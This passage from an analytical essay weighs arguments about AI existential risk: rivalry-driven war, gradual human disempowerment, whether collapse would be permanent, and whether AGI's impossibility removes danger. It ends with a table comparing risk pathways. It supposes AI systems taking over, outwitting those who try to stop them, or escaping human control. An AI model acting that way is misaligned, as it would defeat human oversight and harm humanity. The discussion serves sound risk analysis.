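The early steps are the best supported, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that some of these trends were already emerging in 2022. They describe the later steps only as conceivable. How much the pathway adds to existential risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. To illustrate with invented numbers, if rivalry over AI raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 20 to 22 per cent, and one such war in 50 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the rivalry would add 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percentage points, to existential risk. That increase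 is small, but a two-point rise in the chance of a great-power war would be dreadful even if humanity recovered from the war.

AI may also reduce other risks. Critch and Krueger point out that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI has such benefits but don't try to work out the net effect. So they give reasons to think that AI raises some existential risks, but not that it raises total existential risk.

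Cappelen and colleagues agree that racing to build AI could draw the United States and China into a nuclear conflict before anyone had built a powerful system, but their framework isn't meant to cover such cases. The product of their four numbers may therefore be an upper limit on the risk of destruction by powerful machines, but it isn't one on every existential risk that involves AI.

### Losing influence without a catastrophe

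Humanity could also lose its future without any collapse or war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two possibilities with a simple identity. If *E* is a permanent existential outcome and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of human power that becomes permanent.

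*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and votes and purchases become weaker ways of influencing them. When people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Eventually they may be unable to regain it.

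The argument that people could lose influence as machines take over their work doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a machine that plots against anyone. But how much influence people lose depends on how much of their work machines can do. If AI can do half of all jobs, companies and governments still need people for the other half, and those people can strike or resign. Nearly everyone would become dispensable only if machines could do nearly all the work that gives people bargaining power, including the work of soldiers, police officers and engineers. This comes close to requiring AGI, even if many separate services supplied the abilities, as in Drexler's model.

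If AI never reached that level, people would therefore probably not be completely disempowered, but they could still lose some of their power. A ruler who needed soldiers but no longer needed clerks, teachers or journalists would have fewer people to please. It is uncertain whether such a ruler could keep power for ever. If not, the people's loss of power would be a political disaster of a familiar kind.

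### Grave without being existential

A sceptic can accept that AI may do enormous harm and still deny that the harm would be existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, citing COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency.

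The pandemic supports only part of Kasirzadeh's reply. It showed that a shock can reach every country within months, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections between countries also help with recovery, since places that escape the worst can send food, equipment and skilled people to the others. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but the population eventually recovered. For a collapse to be existential, something would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding even after many centuries, and Kasirzadeh doesn't identify what that would be in her scenario.

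The objection is weaker against outcomes that could sustain themselves. A permanent dystopia would also be an existential catastrophe, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how facial recognition and other surveillance tools give states more power over their citizens. A regime that detected every opponent this way might last much longer than past dictatorships, though no regime has yet shown that it can last for ever.

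Some disagreements about whether a harm is existential are about definitions. Vredenburgh would include a future in which people survive but have very low wellbeing, which the survival-stories framework originally left out. Cappelen and colleagues are open to other definitions but doubt that including such a future would change their estimates much, because competition for resources that drove people down to subsistence would probably continue until they were extinct. But extinction need not follow if a small human population were useful to an AI system or not worth the trouble of removing.

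Sceptics may also say that if AI helps to start a nuclear war, the danger comes from nuclear weapons. This is a fair point about policy, since smaller arsenals would reduce the risk whatever happened with AI. But an event can have two causes, and easing the rivalry over AI would reduce the risk too.

### From "AGI is impossible" to "there is nothing to fear"

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the words "without fear" in Landgrebe and Smith's subtitle would be:

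1. AGI is impossible.
2. Every serious danger from AI requires AGI.
3. Therefore AI poses no serious danger.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but line 2 is false. The false missile warning of 1983 and the stock-market crash of 2010 both involved narrow systems. If we replace "serious" with "existential", those incidents no longer refute line 2, but the line still needs an argument. Someone would have to show that no system short of AGI could be prepotent, and that neither accumulated harm nor a war over AI could do permanent damage. A proof that AGI is impossible doesn't address the last two points.

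The remaining risks would also depend on why AGI is impossible. If machines can never cope with unfamiliar situations, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, there is less reason to fear a machine that outwits everyone who tries to stop it and more reason to fear accidents, because people may still put such machines in charge of important things. Cappelen and colleagues think that if a strong technical plateau is coming, safety researchers should concentrate on preventing harmful malfunctions and on social damage such as misinformation and people's growing dependence on machines.

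| Conclusion | Capability it needs | If AGI is impossible | Present support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence takes over | Far above the best humans in practically every field | It fails | Theoretical arguments about machines that don't exist |
| People seriously lose control of AI systems | Better than the best humans at some powerful skills, such as hacking or strategy, plus planning and an understanding of power | It may survive, depending on whether such skills are possible without AGI | Limited incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, from which people recovered |
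| Harm accumulates until society can't recover | For a collapse, many general-purpose systems in wide use; for rivalry that leads to war, existing AI; for complete disempowerment, something close to AGI | It survives, except for complete disempowerment | Good for some early steps, weak for permanent ruin |
| An accident in a critical system does grave harm | Narrow AI or ordinary software with control over something dangerous | It survives | Past crashes and false alarms, though none has caused a global catastrophe |
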